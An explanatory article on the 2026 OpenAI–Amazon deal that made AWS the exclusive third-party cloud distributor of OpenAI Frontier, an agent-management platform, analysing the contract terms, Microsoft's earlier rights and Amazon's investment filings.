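# AWS as the exclusive third-party cloud distributor of OpenAI Frontier

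## OpenAI, its two cloud partners and the February 2026 deal

OpenAI is an American company that makes ChatGPT and the GPT series of AI models. In February 2026 it launched OpenAI Frontier, a platform on which organisations build, deploy and manage teams of AI agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and other software, with limited human direction. On 27 February, OpenAI and Amazon announced that Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would be the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier.

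The arrangement was part of a much larger agreement and had to be compatible with OpenAI's older partnership with Microsoft, which runs its own cloud business, Azure. OpenAI and Amazon have not published their contract, so outsiders know it from the companies' announcements and journalists' reporting. Much of what they can conclude about it depends on the exact wording of a few press releases.

### What a cloud provider does

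A cloud provider owns large numbers of computers in data centres and rents out their use over the internet. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011), a standard text from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes cloud computing as on-demand access to a shared pool of networks, servers, storage, applications and services, which customers can take up and give back quickly and with little effort. It distinguishes three service models. Under infrastructure as a service, the customer rents processing power and storage and installs its own software. Under platform as a service, the customer rents an environment for running its own programs. Under software as a service, the customer uses a finished application that somebody else operates. One cloud company can offer all three, and the same firm can be its customer for one and its supplier for another,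 which is roughly OpenAI's position with AWS.

An AI developer needs a cloud provider partly for its own computing. Training a model, the stage at which it learns from data, can occupy many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Inference, running the trained model to produce an answer or an action, takes computing every time somebody uses the product, so its cost grows with the number of users. In 2019, when OpenAI had hardly anything to sell, it said that its work needed a great deal of capital for computing power (OpenAI, 2019). By January 2023, it was training all of its models on supercomputers it had built with Microsoft on Azure, and it used Azure for inference as well (OpenAI, 2023).

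Cloud companies also give the developer access to customers. A large business has usually put its cloud provider through a security review, agreed terms with it and set up billing. Often it has also contracted to spend a minimum amount with that provider over a set period, which is known as committed spend. Colleen Kapase, who runs OpenAI's partnerships, gave this as a reason for selling through clouds, telling the trade publication CRN that the clouds have loyal customers who have already committed large budgets (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI’s AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy*). During 2026 OpenAI put offers on the marketplaces of AWS, Google Cloud and Oracle, where customers can buy other companies' software and pay for it on their cloud bill.

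According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise now available in AWS Marketplace*, customers can buy ChatGPT Enterprise, the business edition of ChatGPT, through AWS and count eligible spending toward what they have already committed to AWS. They get the same models and features that OpenAI sells directly. For example, a bank that has committed $50 million over three years but expects to use only $45 million could put the remaining $5 million, which it owes AWS anyway, toward ChatGPT Enterprise.

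AWS is the largest cloud business by revenue, and Azure is its main rival. AWS took in $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while Microsoft put Azure's revenue at an annual rate of $133 billion, or about $33 billion a quarter (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*).

Amazon Bedrock is the AWS service through which customers use AI models. AWS says Bedrock offers more than 100 models from Amazon and other developers, including Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and now OpenAI. A customer's program sends a request through an API (application programming interface, which lets one piece of software call another). AWS runs the model and returns the answer the same way, so the customer doesn't manage the machines.

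Bedrock mostly adds security and management features around a model. Amazon (2026) lists access permissions, private network connections, encryption and activity logs, which work with OpenAI's models as they do with the rest of a customer's AWS systems. Price does not seem to be the attraction, since the charges given in AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) match OpenAI's own rates. Microsoft had a comparable product much earlier, the Azure OpenAI Service, which let businesses use OpenAI's models on Azure.

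### From Microsoft's exclusivity to a second supplier

AWS was OpenAI's first cloud partner. According to the technology news site GeekWire, AWS provided computing when the laboratory began in 2015, and OpenAI left because Amazon was petty about terms and conditions.

Microsoft then took its place. On 22 July 2019 it invested $1 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI announced that Microsoft would become its exclusive cloud provider. The two companies were to develop a hardware and software platform within Azure. OpenAI needed to fund its research but did not want to become a product company, so it chose to license some of its technology, with Microsoft as the preferred partner for bringing it to market. Microsoft therefore supplied OpenAI's computing and offered a route to its customers from the beginning.

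Microsoft invested again in 2021 and in January 2023. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI wrote that Azure would "remain" the exclusive cloud provider for all its research, API and product workloads. The exclusivity was already in the 2019 announcement, although some later accounts, including SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI and Microsoft revise the terms of their AI partnership* (2026), date it to 2023.

Microsoft first loosened its exclusivity on 21 January 2025, when it replaced its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft could now choose to supply any new capacity before OpenAI went to another provider. It also allowed OpenAI to build additional capacity, mainly for research and training. According to GeekWire, the change cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on Stargate, a $500 billion AI infrastructure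 project announced the same day. OpenAI also made a large new purchase commitment to Azure.

Microsoft remained the only cloud company that could sell the OpenAI API. The API continued to run on Azure, and developers could get it from OpenAI directly or through Microsoft's service. Microsoft said that this exclusivity, its rights to use OpenAI's technology and the sharing of revenue in both directions continued under a contract that ran through 2030. OpenAI had gained some freedom over where it bought computing, but it still could not let other clouds resell its API.

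OpenAI used that freedom to go back to Amazon. On 3 November 2025, after renegotiating with Microsoft again in October, OpenAI (2025) announced an agreement to buy $38 billion of computing from AWS over seven years. The deal gave it access to hundreds of thousands of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most AI developers use to train and run their models, with room to add tens of millions of ordinary processors for agents. OpenAI was to start using AWS immediately and aimed to have all the capacity in place before the end of 2026. It planned to use the machines to run ChatGPT and train new models.

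Thousands of AWS customers were already using OpenAI's open-weight models, whose trained parameters OpenAI publishes for others to download and run. Bedrock had added these models earlier in 2025. It did not offer OpenAI's most capable models, known as frontier models, and the November announcement gave AWS no role in selling them.

### The announcement of 27 February 2026

The February agreement went well beyond computing. OpenAI (2026) and Amazon released nearly the same text, which has these parts:

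- OpenAI and AWS would together build a Stateful Runtime Environment on Bedrock, a system that keeps an agent's memory, tool state and permissions between steps. They expected to launch it within a few months.
- AWS would become the "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" for Frontier.
- OpenAI would use about 2 gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, the AI chip that Amazon designs itself. The companies measure the capacity in electrical power, as is usual for large data centres. The commitment covers Trainium3 and its successor Trainium4, which Amazon expected to begin delivering in 2027.
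- The two companies would develop customised OpenAI models for Amazon's own customer-facing products, to sit beside Amazon's Nova models.
- OpenAI would expand its $38 billion computing agreement with AWS by $100 billion over eight years.
- Amazon would invest $50 billion in OpenAI, $15 billion of it at the start and the other $35 billion once certain conditions were met.

The opposite of "stateful" in the first item is "stateless", a term that matters a good deal for Microsoft's rights. A stateless API treats each request to a model as separate, so the caller must resend any history the model needs. GeekWire compares a stateless call to asking one question and getting one answer, unlike systems that remember context and work on a task over time.

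The $100 billion expansion includes the Trainium commitment. OpenAI pays that sum to AWS for computing, while Amazon pays OpenAI $50 billion for a stake in the company. Amazon's investment was part of a $110 billion funding round that also included SoftBank and Nvidia.

Analysts at William Blair, an investment bank, estimated that OpenAI's spending on computing would bring AWS roughly $17 billion a year if spread evenly, or about 11% of the revenue that forecasters then expected AWS to have in 2026. GeekWire applies this estimate to the added $100 billion, but that amount over eight years comes to only $12.5 billion a year. The estimate fits better if it includes the earlier $38 billion, since $138 billion over eight years is $17.25 billion a year.

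Most of the announcement concerned the future. Amazon added a legal notice that actual results could differ materially because of uncertainties including the development of the Stateful Runtime Environment and the delivery of Trainium chips. Such notices are routine for listed American companies, so this one means little by itself. Neither company gave a date from which customers could buy Frontier through AWS.

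Under the distribution arrangement, AWS sells Frontier to other organisations on OpenAI's behalf. This is separate from the computing purchase, in which OpenAI pays AWS for the use of chips and data centres to run its own workloads. Going by the plain meaning of the announcement, an insurance company that wanted agents to help with its claims could order Frontier through AWS, and the product would still be OpenAI's. OpenAI and Amazon did not announce how they would divide such a payment.

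The two arrangements also differ in exclusivity. The word "exclusive" appears only in the passage about distributing Frontier. OpenAI did not promise to buy all its computing from AWS, and it remained a very large Azure customer. The right to distribute a product also does not determine who hosts it, because a cloud company can sell software that runs on a competitor's computers.

### Timeline, February to December 2026

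- 5 February: OpenAI launches Frontier.
- 27 February: OpenAI and Amazon announce their partnership, including AWS's exclusive role in distributing Frontier.
- 27 February: Microsoft and OpenAI state jointly that Azure will continue to host Frontier and remains the exclusive cloud for stateless OpenAI APIs.
- 27 April: Microsoft and OpenAI announce an amended agreement that lets OpenAI serve all its products on any cloud; SiliconANGLE reports it the same day.
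- 28 April: OpenAI (2026) and AWS open limited previews on Bedrock of OpenAI's models, its coding agent Codex, and Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, a service for running agents that keep context over long tasks.
- 1 June: AWS makes GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex generally available on Bedrock.
- 9 July: Amazon announces general availability of three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, on Bedrock.
- 11 August: Amazon announces two OpenAI cybersecurity models on Bedrock for eligible customers.
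- 8 September: Amazon announces general availability of GPT-6 Astra on Bedrock.
- 9 November: OpenAI begins selling ChatGPT Enterprise through AWS Marketplace.
- 1 December: OpenAI (2026) and AWS announce access to GPT-6 Cyber, credits and joint engineering support for eligible AWS customers, with Managed Agents in public preview.

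## What OpenAI Frontier is

OpenAI Frontier is a platform for building and managing AI agents, not a frontier model. A company can use it to build agents or bring in ones it already has, connect them to its internal systems, set what each agent may do and check how well it works. Frontier gives agents access to OpenAI's models, but customers can also use it to manage agents that run on another developer's model.

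In its launch post of 5 February, OpenAI (2026) argues that the way companies build and run agents holds them back more than the models' intelligence does. Departments set up agents separately, each agent has access to only part of the company's data, and every new one can add complexity. OpenAI modelled its solution, Frontier, on how firms treat new employees, who get training, feedback on their work, and access to only certain systems. It calls agents "AI coworkers" and describes teams hiring them. The analogy explains the design fairly well, though it makes ordinary access control and software testing sound newer than they are.

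### The layers of the platform

OpenAI's diagram of Frontier has three layers beneath the agents: business context at the bottom, then agent execution, then evaluation and optimisation. Security controls apply to all of them. Employees reach the agents through ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's Atlas web browser or the business applications they already use.

Suppose a home insurer uses an agent to handle water damage claims, and a customer claims $4,200 for a burst pipe.

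The business context layer connects agents to the company's data. The insurer might keep the policy in a data warehouse (a central store of company data), the customer's history in customer relationship management (CRM) software, the plumber's report in a ticketing tool and the coverage rules in an internal manual. Without shared connections, programmers would have to link each new agent to each of these systems. Frontier is meant to give all the agents the same access to this information, within their permissions. It is also meant to give them what OpenAI calls a "semantic layer", a common account of what the data mean. For example, the claims agent may need to know that "date of loss" in one system means the same as "incident date" in another. OpenAI gave few technical details. According to TechTarget's *OpenAI Frontier AI agent platform targets enterprises*, the only specific detail available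 at launch was support for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for linking agents to tools and data.

Agent execution is the environment where the agent works. A model only produces output, so other software has to open files, run code and move the task from one step to the next. Here the agent would check that the policy was in force on the day the pipe burst, compare the plumber's invoice with usual prices, subtract a $500 deductible and draft a letter offering $3,700. It could also store memories of past claims to use in later ones. OpenAI says agents can run on a customer's local machines, in the customer's own cloud or on computers that OpenAI hosts.

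The evaluation layer is for checking how well agents work, since an agent that does well in a demonstration can do badly in daily use. *Management for Agents*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, infers from OpenAI's promotional images that customers can score agents against known correct answers or have a language model judge qualities such as politeness. The insurer could run its agent on 200 closed claims and compare the results with its human adjusters' decisions. If the two agreed on 184, the agent would score 92%. If 12 of the 16 disagreements involved slow leaks, which the policy excludes, the insurer would know what to fix and could then rerun the same claims.

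OpenAI says agents improve through this feedback, but does not explain in the launch post whether the feedback changes the agent's instructions, its stored memories or the model itself. The insurer would probably care, because it can read and reverse an edited instruction much more easily than a change to a model.

Finally, each agent has its own identity and permissions. If agents used employees' logins, the insurer would struggle to tell whether a person or a program had changed a record. OpenAI says on its product page that customers can limit an agent's access to what its task requires, and that detailed logs make its actions auditable. The insurer might let the agent read policies and draft letters, but authorise payments only up to $1,000. A human adjuster would then have to approve the $3,700.

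That approval step is part of the invented example. OpenAI describes permissions and guardrails for Frontier in its launch post and on the product page, but no procedure for human approval. It also says the platform is "aligned" with security standards including SOC 2 Type II and ISO/IEC 27001. These standards cover how an organisation protects information, so they are not evidence that an agent decides claims correctly.

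### Software and engineers

Frontier was partly a service at launch. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechTarget that it would bundle existing products, including ChatGPT Enterprise and two sets of tools for building agents, the Agents SDK and AgentKit. OpenAI would also send its own staff, called "forward-deployed engineers", to work inside the customer's organisation and connect these products to the customer's systems. The spokesperson expected much of that work to be custom.

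Customers may well need the help. According to the technology news site The Decoder, when the French retailer Fnac tested models from OpenAI and Google for customer support, the agents kept mixing up serial numbers. The system reportedly worked only after another AI company, AI21 Labs, stepped in. At the time OpenAI had about 60 such engineers and more than 200 people in technical support, and The Decoder suggested that the need for hands-on work could slow the growth of its agent business. In November 2026 OpenAI was still offering engineers with Frontier, by then from The OpenAI Deployment Company. A cloud company can easily add a software licence to a customer's bill, but it can't increase the number of these engineers.

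### How it differs from a model or ChatGPT Enterprise

Suppose the insurer used an OpenAI model through the API instead. Its programmers would send the model the text of a claim and get back an answer, such as a summary or a recommendation. They would have to build or buy the connections to the policy records, the permissions, the tests and the logs. This would give the insurer a lot of control, and the API may be all it needs for one narrow task.

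With ChatGPT Enterprise, an adjuster could upload the plumber's report, ask whether the policy seems to cover the damage and then decide what to do. According to *OpenAI announces Frontier, an AI agent platform for enterprises* (Goldman, 2026), OpenAI pitched ChatGPT Enterprise in 2023 as a tool for human employees, whereas Frontier is more about agents that log into applications and carry out work with little supervision.

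Frontier overlaps with ChatGPT Enterprise. Employees can work with Frontier agents in ChatGPT Enterprise, among other places, and ChatGPT Enterprise can also act on other software. The clearest difference is that a company uses Frontier to administer its agents as a group.

### Agents from other companies

OpenAI designed Frontier to manage agents built by the customer, by OpenAI or by other vendors. This is an important reason the right to distribute it could be worth more than the right to distribute one model.

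A customer can replace a model fairly easily, since Bedrock alone offers plenty of others and a program written for one can often use another after modest changes. A management platform is harder to remove, because the customer has connected its data to it, written permission rules for it and built up test results and agent memories. Suppose the insurer has 30 agents and 10 of them use an OpenAI model. The seller of that model earns money from those 10, while the seller of Frontier could have a part in running all 30 and any agents the insurer adds later. How much that is worth depends on how OpenAI charges, which it has not published.

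OpenAI's promise to use open standards weakens this argument somewhat. The company says customers won't have to adopt new formats or abandon their existing agents, and a connection built on an open standard should be easier to reuse elsewhere. But in the launch post OpenAI does not discuss how a customer would move permission rules, test history or agents' memories to a competing platform.

Frontier has many competitors. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches OpenAI Frontier, aims to be AI agent orchestrator* calls it, taken by itself, "yet another agent builder and control tower tool" and compares it to ServiceNow's AI Control Tower. Microsoft had released a similar platform, Agent 365, a few months earlier. According to *Management for Agents*, Agent 365 focuses more on security and governance, while Frontier has more features for building and improving agents. In *OpenAI Frontier*,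 Ashley, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2026) at the research firm Futurum expected the launch to intensify competition over this layer of business software.

OpenAI's weakness in that competition is its short history with large companies. Mark Beccue, an analyst at Omdia, told TechTarget that most rivals already had account managers, contracts and customers' trust, which take years to build. OpenAI answered that it had been expanding its sales force for some time and had sold more than 6 million ChatGPT Enterprise seats. AWS has the kind of relationships Beccue described, which is a plausible reason for OpenAI to want it as a distributor.

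### Power over the connected software

Investors in business software companies reacted nervously to Frontier and to similar products from Anthropic. Companies such as Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, and Workday, which sells human resources software, often charge a fee for each employee who uses the product. Goldman explains that if an agent can carry out a sales process without anybody logging into Salesforce, those fees become hard to justify. The software might still hold the data, but OpenAI would stand between the software's maker and the customer.

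A software company whose agents rely on Frontier for context is subject to OpenAI's terms. The company might have no other practical way to reach the shared data, and OpenAI could raise its charges or favour its own agents. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done either.

Fidji Simo, OpenAI's CEO of Applications at the launch, replied that OpenAI would not build everything itself and that businesses would need many different partners. She said Frontier could be an important way for some software companies to sell to large firms. OpenAI named six young companies as its first Frontier Partners: Abridge, Clay, Ambience, Decagon, Harvey and Sierra.

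This reply addresses OpenAI's intentions more than its power. A company that relies on a distribution channel is exposed to whichever company controls it, whatever that company intends. OpenAI's later conduct also doesn't entirely support the reply. In July 2026 it launched Presence, a product for customer-support agents among other uses, and customer support is the main business of Decagon and Sierra.

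Established software companies are better defended because they hold the data. Salesforce and Microsoft sell agents that work inside their own products, and Goldman describes them as betting that customers will prefer these to a general agent that works across all their software. Constellation Research thinks Frontier could appeal to businesses that want to avoid being locked into a software vendor's platform, although it adds that the big cloud companies look more neutral than OpenAI. The objection seems right about where control of the context layer could lead, but for now a platform in limited release probably has little power over a company the size of Salesforce.

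### First customers and their results

OpenAI named HP, Intuit, Oracle, State Farm, Thermo Fisher and Uber among the first to adopt Frontier. It said dozens of existing customers, including BBVA, Cisco and T-Mobile, had already "piloted Frontier's approach". Axios' *OpenAI launches platform to manage AI agents* (2026) reports that dozens of companies had already adopted Frontier, which is more than OpenAI claimed in its post. Large deployments took longer. HP agreed in June to use Frontier across its global operations, and the two companies described HP as one of the first to adopt the platform at scale, CIO Dive reported.

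The launch post contains some impressive results from customers that OpenAI does not name:

- At a manufacturer, agents cut production optimisation work from six weeks to one day.
- At an investment company, they gave salespeople over 90% more time with customers.
- At an energy producer, they helped raise output by up to 5%, adding more than $1 billion in revenue.
- In hardware testing, they cut the time needed to find the cause of a failure from about four hours to a few minutes.

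These are OpenAI's claims, and they are hard for outsiders to evaluate because OpenAI doesn't say how the customers measured the gains, what the agents cost or how often they were wrong. It also omits the baselines for the sales and energy results. Spending 90% more time with customers would mean nine extra hours a week for a salesperson who used to spend ten, but less than two for one who used to spend two. A 5% rise in output that brings in $1 billion implies sales of about $20 billion, but OpenAI doesn't give the period or explain how it separated the agents' contribution from other factors that affect output.

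It is also unclear whether any of these customers used Frontier. OpenAI presents the first three as examples of what it had seen over the past few years, before Frontier was on sale. TechTarget reported that the aim was for the six initial customers to match such outcomes, so the figures seem closer to targets for Frontier than to evidence about it.

HP's results are more specific, but OpenAI credits most of them to its models and ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) reports that one HP engineer used its models to get through 122 pull requests (proposed changes to software) across 43 projects within weeks. A security team fixed several bugs in a day, work that it estimated could otherwise have taken up to a month. HP also estimated that ChatGPT freed roughly 82 hours a week for its security staff, a figure OpenAI calls a "directional estimate". HP was to use Frontier mainly in the next phase, to track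 which agents were running, what information they could use and how well they performed.

Frontier may still work, but OpenAI does not report a fair test of it. Such a test would compare similar teams with and without Frontier, using the same models, and count errors as well as hours saved.

### Release status and later products

OpenAI released Frontier to "a limited set of customers" and promised broader availability over the next few months. An OpenAI spokesperson told TechTarget that Frontier was not yet a generally available packaged product. OpenAI also did not disclose the price, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Frontier gives AI agents employee-like identities, shared context, and enterprise permissions* noted.

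In April, Frontier was still central to OpenAI's plans. In *The next phase of enterprise AI*, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Dresser (2026), wrote that Frontier would govern all of a company's agents, and that employees would work in a single AI "superapp" that combined ChatGPT, Codex and other tools.

OpenAI then launched several products that overlap with Frontier. The closest is Presence, which OpenAI (2026) announced on 22 July for agents that handle specific jobs, such as insurance claims, by voice or chat. The customer sets what the agent may do, when it needs approval and when a person should take over, and can test it in simulations before release. On its help page, OpenAI describes Presence as a managed platform in limited general availability, priced separately for each deployment. Much of this resembles Frontier, as does the use of engineers, and BBVA was an early customer of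 both. But OpenAI doesn't mention the Frontier platform in the announcement or on the help page, so Presence could be an application built on Frontier, a separate product or a partial replacement.

ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI launched on 9 July, is easier to tell apart from Frontier. OpenAI's release notes describe it as an agent for longer tasks that works across connected apps and files and produces finished documents, while the user follows its progress and approves important actions. *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT Work, an agentic tool for automating business workflows* (Wheatley, 2026) covered it as a business tool, but individual subscribers can use it too. Judging from Dresser's plan, it looks like a step toward the superapp, which would make it a complement to Frontier.

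In September, OpenAI began offering to run cloud agents that a customer's programmers start through an API (*Introducing the Agents API*, 2026). This service partly overlaps with Frontier's execution layer. OpenAI also launched dots in 2026, which its *Recent news* lists under the title "Introducing dots". OpenAI does not mention dots on Frontier's product page, and it is unclear how the two are related.

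By late 2026 Frontier was less prominent in OpenAI's publicity. *The Work Now Within Reach* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's finance chief, lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work, Codex and applications built on the API as products that benefit from the company's research, but does not include Frontier in the list. In the first half of November, Frontier was also missing from the new items on OpenAI's front page for business customers. This is weak evidence, since a product launched in February would not necessarily appear in a list of news.

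On 19 November, OpenAI's product page still used the name Frontier and presented it as a single platform for operating AI coworkers, with the same layers as in February. The page had no price and no indication of whether any business could buy it. OpenAI does not appear to have announced general availability.

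## What "exclusive third-party cloud distribution" covers

OpenAI and Amazon did not define the phrase "exclusive third-party cloud distribution provider" in their announcement. In its ordinary sense, the phrase means that AWS is the only outside cloud company that may supply Frontier to customers, while OpenAI remains free to sell it directly. This reading is based on a press release, and the contract may define the terms more narrowly or broadly.

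### The phrase word by word

"Exclusive" means that OpenAI may not appoint another third-party cloud distributor for Frontier. The promise seems to bind only OpenAI. The companies did not announce that AWS would stop selling competitors' models or Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, its own tools for running agents, or that it would favour Frontier over them.

The term "third-party" means OpenAI can still sell Frontier directly. In a direct sale, the two parties are OpenAI and the customer, so a third party is any other company that sells the product. If AWS were the "exclusive distributor" without that qualifier, OpenAI might have to send every buyer to AWS.

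Microsoft probably counts as a third party, even though it owned about 27% of OpenAI, as CIO Dive notes. In the letter that governs most of Amazon's investment, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), Amazon and OpenAI agreed that an investor is not an affiliate of OpenAI merely because of its investment, and they named Microsoft as an example. That definition applies only to the letter, but it would be odd for them to take the opposite view in another contract signed on the same day.

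"Cloud" is the vaguest word in the phrase. On the more natural reading, it limits the bar to one type of seller. GeekWire reads it this way, writing that businesses that want Frontier through an outside cloud provider have to go through Amazon. This reading clearly covers Google Cloud, which competes with AWS in renting out computers. It may also cover a firm such as Salesforce, which sells finished applications over the internet, because the NIST definition counts those as cloud services too. But "cloud" could also describe the method of supply, in which case the bar would apply to any outsider that delivers Frontier over the internet, including a consultancy.

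"Distribution" concerns supply to customers and does not settle whose computers run the product.

The exclusivity also applies to one named product, Frontier. The phrase does not prevent Google from selling ChatGPT Enterprise separately, even though Frontier included it at launch. It is less clear whether the exclusivity would cover a similar platform under another name, which OpenAI arguably offered with Presence in July. A careful lawyer for AWS would have asked for a clause on successor products, but the companies have not disclosed one.

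Journalists have often shortened the phrase in ways that change its meaning. CIO Dive calls AWS the "exclusive cloud distributor", which leaves out OpenAI's right to sell Frontier, and later refers to AWS's "exclusive operation" of Frontier, which suggests that AWS alone runs it. PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* calls AWS the "exclusive third-party cloud provider", which readers could easily take to mean hosting. The companies did not announce exclusive operation or exclusive hosting.

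### How it differs from other deals

AWS could have agreed to several more familiar arrangements with OpenAI, and each would have had different consequences.

| Arrangement | May OpenAI sell the product itself? | May other cloud companies sell it? | Who runs it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resale | Yes | Yes | Either company, as they agree |
| Exclusive third-party cloud distribution | Yes | No | Not settled by the phrase |
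| Exclusive licence | Often not, within the scope of the licence | No, unless the licensee permits it | Usually the licensee |
| Exclusive hosting | Yes | Yes, if the product stays on the host's computers | The host |

OpenAI's other partnerships include versions of these arrangements. Its offers on several cloud marketplaces resemble ordinary resale. Microsoft is the exclusive cloud for stateless OpenAI APIs, which is partly an exclusive hosting arrangement. According to GeekWire, Microsoft also held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property in February and used it in its own products, such as Copilot. OpenAI kept using that technology itself, so an "exclusive" licence need not shut out the owner, and its scope depends on the contract.

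AWS's right to Frontier is closest to ordinary resale, except that OpenAI has promised not to give any rival cloud the same deal. The companies did not announce any right for AWS to alter Frontier, rebrand it or use its underlying code.

### Five buyers

If the home insurer from the earlier examples decided to get Frontier on 28 February 2026, the day after the announcement, its options would depend on where it wanted to buy.

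The insurer may buy Frontier directly from OpenAI. This follows from the text, because OpenAI is not a third party to its own sales. The insurer would still have to be among the limited set of customers that OpenAI was accepting. We can fairly safely infer that it would not need an AWS account.

If the insurer is an AWS customer, the text gives AWS the right to sell it Frontier. The text gives no date, so on 28 February the insurer would have had to wait or go to OpenAI. It remains free to go to OpenAI even if all its systems are on AWS. A purchase through AWS would presumably count toward the insurer's committed spend, as ChatGPT Enterprise purchases later did on AWS Marketplace, but this is an inference because the February announcement contained no billing terms for Frontier.

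If the insurer is an Azure customer, it still cannot buy Frontier from Microsoft. This follows from the text, provided that Microsoft counts as a third party. The insurer can buy from OpenAI and could then probably connect Frontier to claims data stored on Azure. That last point is an inference, based on the fact that Frontier's agents can run in a customer's own cloud and that a limit on who sells a product does not normally limit where the buyer keeps its data. The insurer would lose some convenience, such as paying for Frontier on its Azure bill.

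**If the insurer is a Google Cloud customer**, the text bars Google from supplying Frontier, but the insurer can again go to OpenAI. The phrase alone does not settle whether OpenAI could list Frontier on Google's marketplace. OpenAI might argue that it is the seller there and that Google only collects the money. That argument seems weak, because a listing would let Google's customers put their committed spend toward Frontier, which is a large part of what AWS offers as a distributor.

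**Through a consultancy.** OpenAI had already launched a partner programme called Frontier Alliances, which Constellation Research's *Amazon, OpenAI forge multi-faceted partnership* lists among its related coverage. If a consultancy in the programme connects Frontier to the insurer's systems and the insurer signs its contract with OpenAI, the exclusivity wording allows it, because no outside company is distributing the product. The wording doesn't directly address a consultancy that buys Frontier and resells it. The natural reading permits the sale, since a consultancy is a third party but not usually a cloud company, though a broader reading of "cloud distribution" might not. A consultancy that sold Frontier together with rented Google servers for one fee would be closer to breaching the exclusivity, and AWS would have some reason to object.

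The insurer can get Frontier in all of these cases, but the exclusivity limits which companies it can buy through, so some of the early commentary seems slightly overstated. Jason Wong, an analyst at Gartner, told CIO Dive that the deal was a "gamechanger" for competition between clouds because Frontier includes the governance, identity management and monitoring that large companies want. This is plausible for customers who insist on buying through their cloud provider, but less so for a company on Azure that is willing to sign a contract with OpenAI.

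By appointing AWS alone, OpenAI also gave up two sales channels with a larger combined market share than the one it gained, although many large companies use more than one cloud. CIO Dive cites estimates from Synergy Research Group that put Amazon's share of the cloud market at 28%, Microsoft's at 21% and Google's at 14%. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had offered its models through all three. Constellation Research nevertheless thought that Frontier could be "hampered" without Amazon, since OpenAI had until then sold its models mainly through Azure. That doesn't explain why OpenAI agreed to have only one distributor, but the money and computing in the rest of the deal are a likely reason.

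### The contracts in Amazon's filings

Companies listed in the United States have to report important contracts to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator. In Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), filed on the day of the announcement, Amazon disclosed three new agreements with OpenAI:

- an equity commitment letter, under which Amazon would buy a further $35 billion of OpenAI shares after its initial $15 billion;
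- a commercial arrangement, mainly for AWS to provide cloud services to OpenAI;
- a Joint Collaboration Agreement, under which "certain services using OpenAI models" would become available to Amazon and on AWS.

Amazon published only the equity commitment letter, with parts blacked out. Its one-sentence description of the Joint Collaboration Agreement mentions neither Frontier nor exclusivity. AWS's exclusive right is most likely in that agreement, because it deals with OpenAI services on AWS and is between Amazon Web Services, Inc. and OpenAI's operating company. But this is an inference, and the right could be in another contract.

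The first $15 billion was due on 31 March 2026, subject to some closing conditions. For the other $35 billion, the letter set out three routes:

- Amazon could choose to buy some or all of the shares at any time.
- If OpenAI reached an undisclosed milestone, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares five business days after receiving notice.
- If OpenAI gave notice that it was going to list its shares on a US stock market, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares. Payment was due four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its registration statement, known as a Form S-1, whichever came later.

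Every route had conditions. For example, Amazon did not have to pay if OpenAI was bankrupt or had agreed to sell itself, or if regulators had not given the necessary approvals. Amazon blacked out two more conditions under the heading "Commercial Agreements". They may have let Amazon withhold the money if OpenAI broke its contracts with AWS, but this is a guess.

They have also had to guess at the milestone. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) cites a *Financial Times* report that the milestone was artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks. GeekWire doubts that AGI played a part, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC that the company was not making new deals that "stop when AGI gets reached". Altman's remark does not really rule out an AGI milestone, because a deal could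 release money when OpenAI reaches AGI without ending then.

Amazon's obligation to buy the shares was to expire on 31 December 2028, or earlier if either side validly terminated the Joint Collaboration Agreement.

### What the link did to each side's incentives

While the $35 billion was unpaid, this rule gave OpenAI a strong reason to keep the collaboration going. If the Joint Collaboration Agreement contained the Frontier exclusivity, and OpenAI broke it by appointing Google as a second distributor, AWS might have been able to terminate the agreement, depending on the termination clause, which is unpublished. OpenAI would then have lost its distributor and its claim to the money.

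Amazon's incentive depended on OpenAI's value. The share count and total price in the letter work out to about $687.69 a share, the same as for the first $15 billion, and that price was fixed. If OpenAI's shares had gained 20%, the remaining shares would have been worth $42 billion, and by losing the agreement Amazon would have lost the chance to buy them for $35 billion. If the shares had instead fallen 20%, the remaining ones would have been worth $28 billion, and Amazon would have been $7 billion better off without the obligation to buy them.

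OpenAI's financial interest was the opposite of Amazon's. After a large rise in its value, OpenAI could have sold the same shares to someone else for more, so the link would have constrained it less. After a fall, it would have badly needed Amazon's promise just when Amazon had the most reason to withdraw. But only a termination under the agreement's terms would end the commitment, and a company that wilfully and materially breached the letter before termination would remain liable.

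The rule therefore protected the arrangement most while OpenAI's share value stayed near the agreed price, as it seems to have done for the first few months. Investors valued OpenAI at $730 billion before the funding round and about $852 billion after it, an increase roughly equal to the $122 billion OpenAI eventually raised.

### Whether Amazon has paid

Amazon has paid the full $50 billion. In its first-quarter report, filed on 30 April, Amazon (2026) recorded the $15 billion purchase and described the $35 billion as a commitment still to be met. According to PYMNTS, Amazon disclosed in its next quarterly report, on 31 July, that it had invested another $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June. *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, from the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体), gives the same amounts and adds that Amazon's preferred shares will convert to common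 stock if OpenAI goes public.

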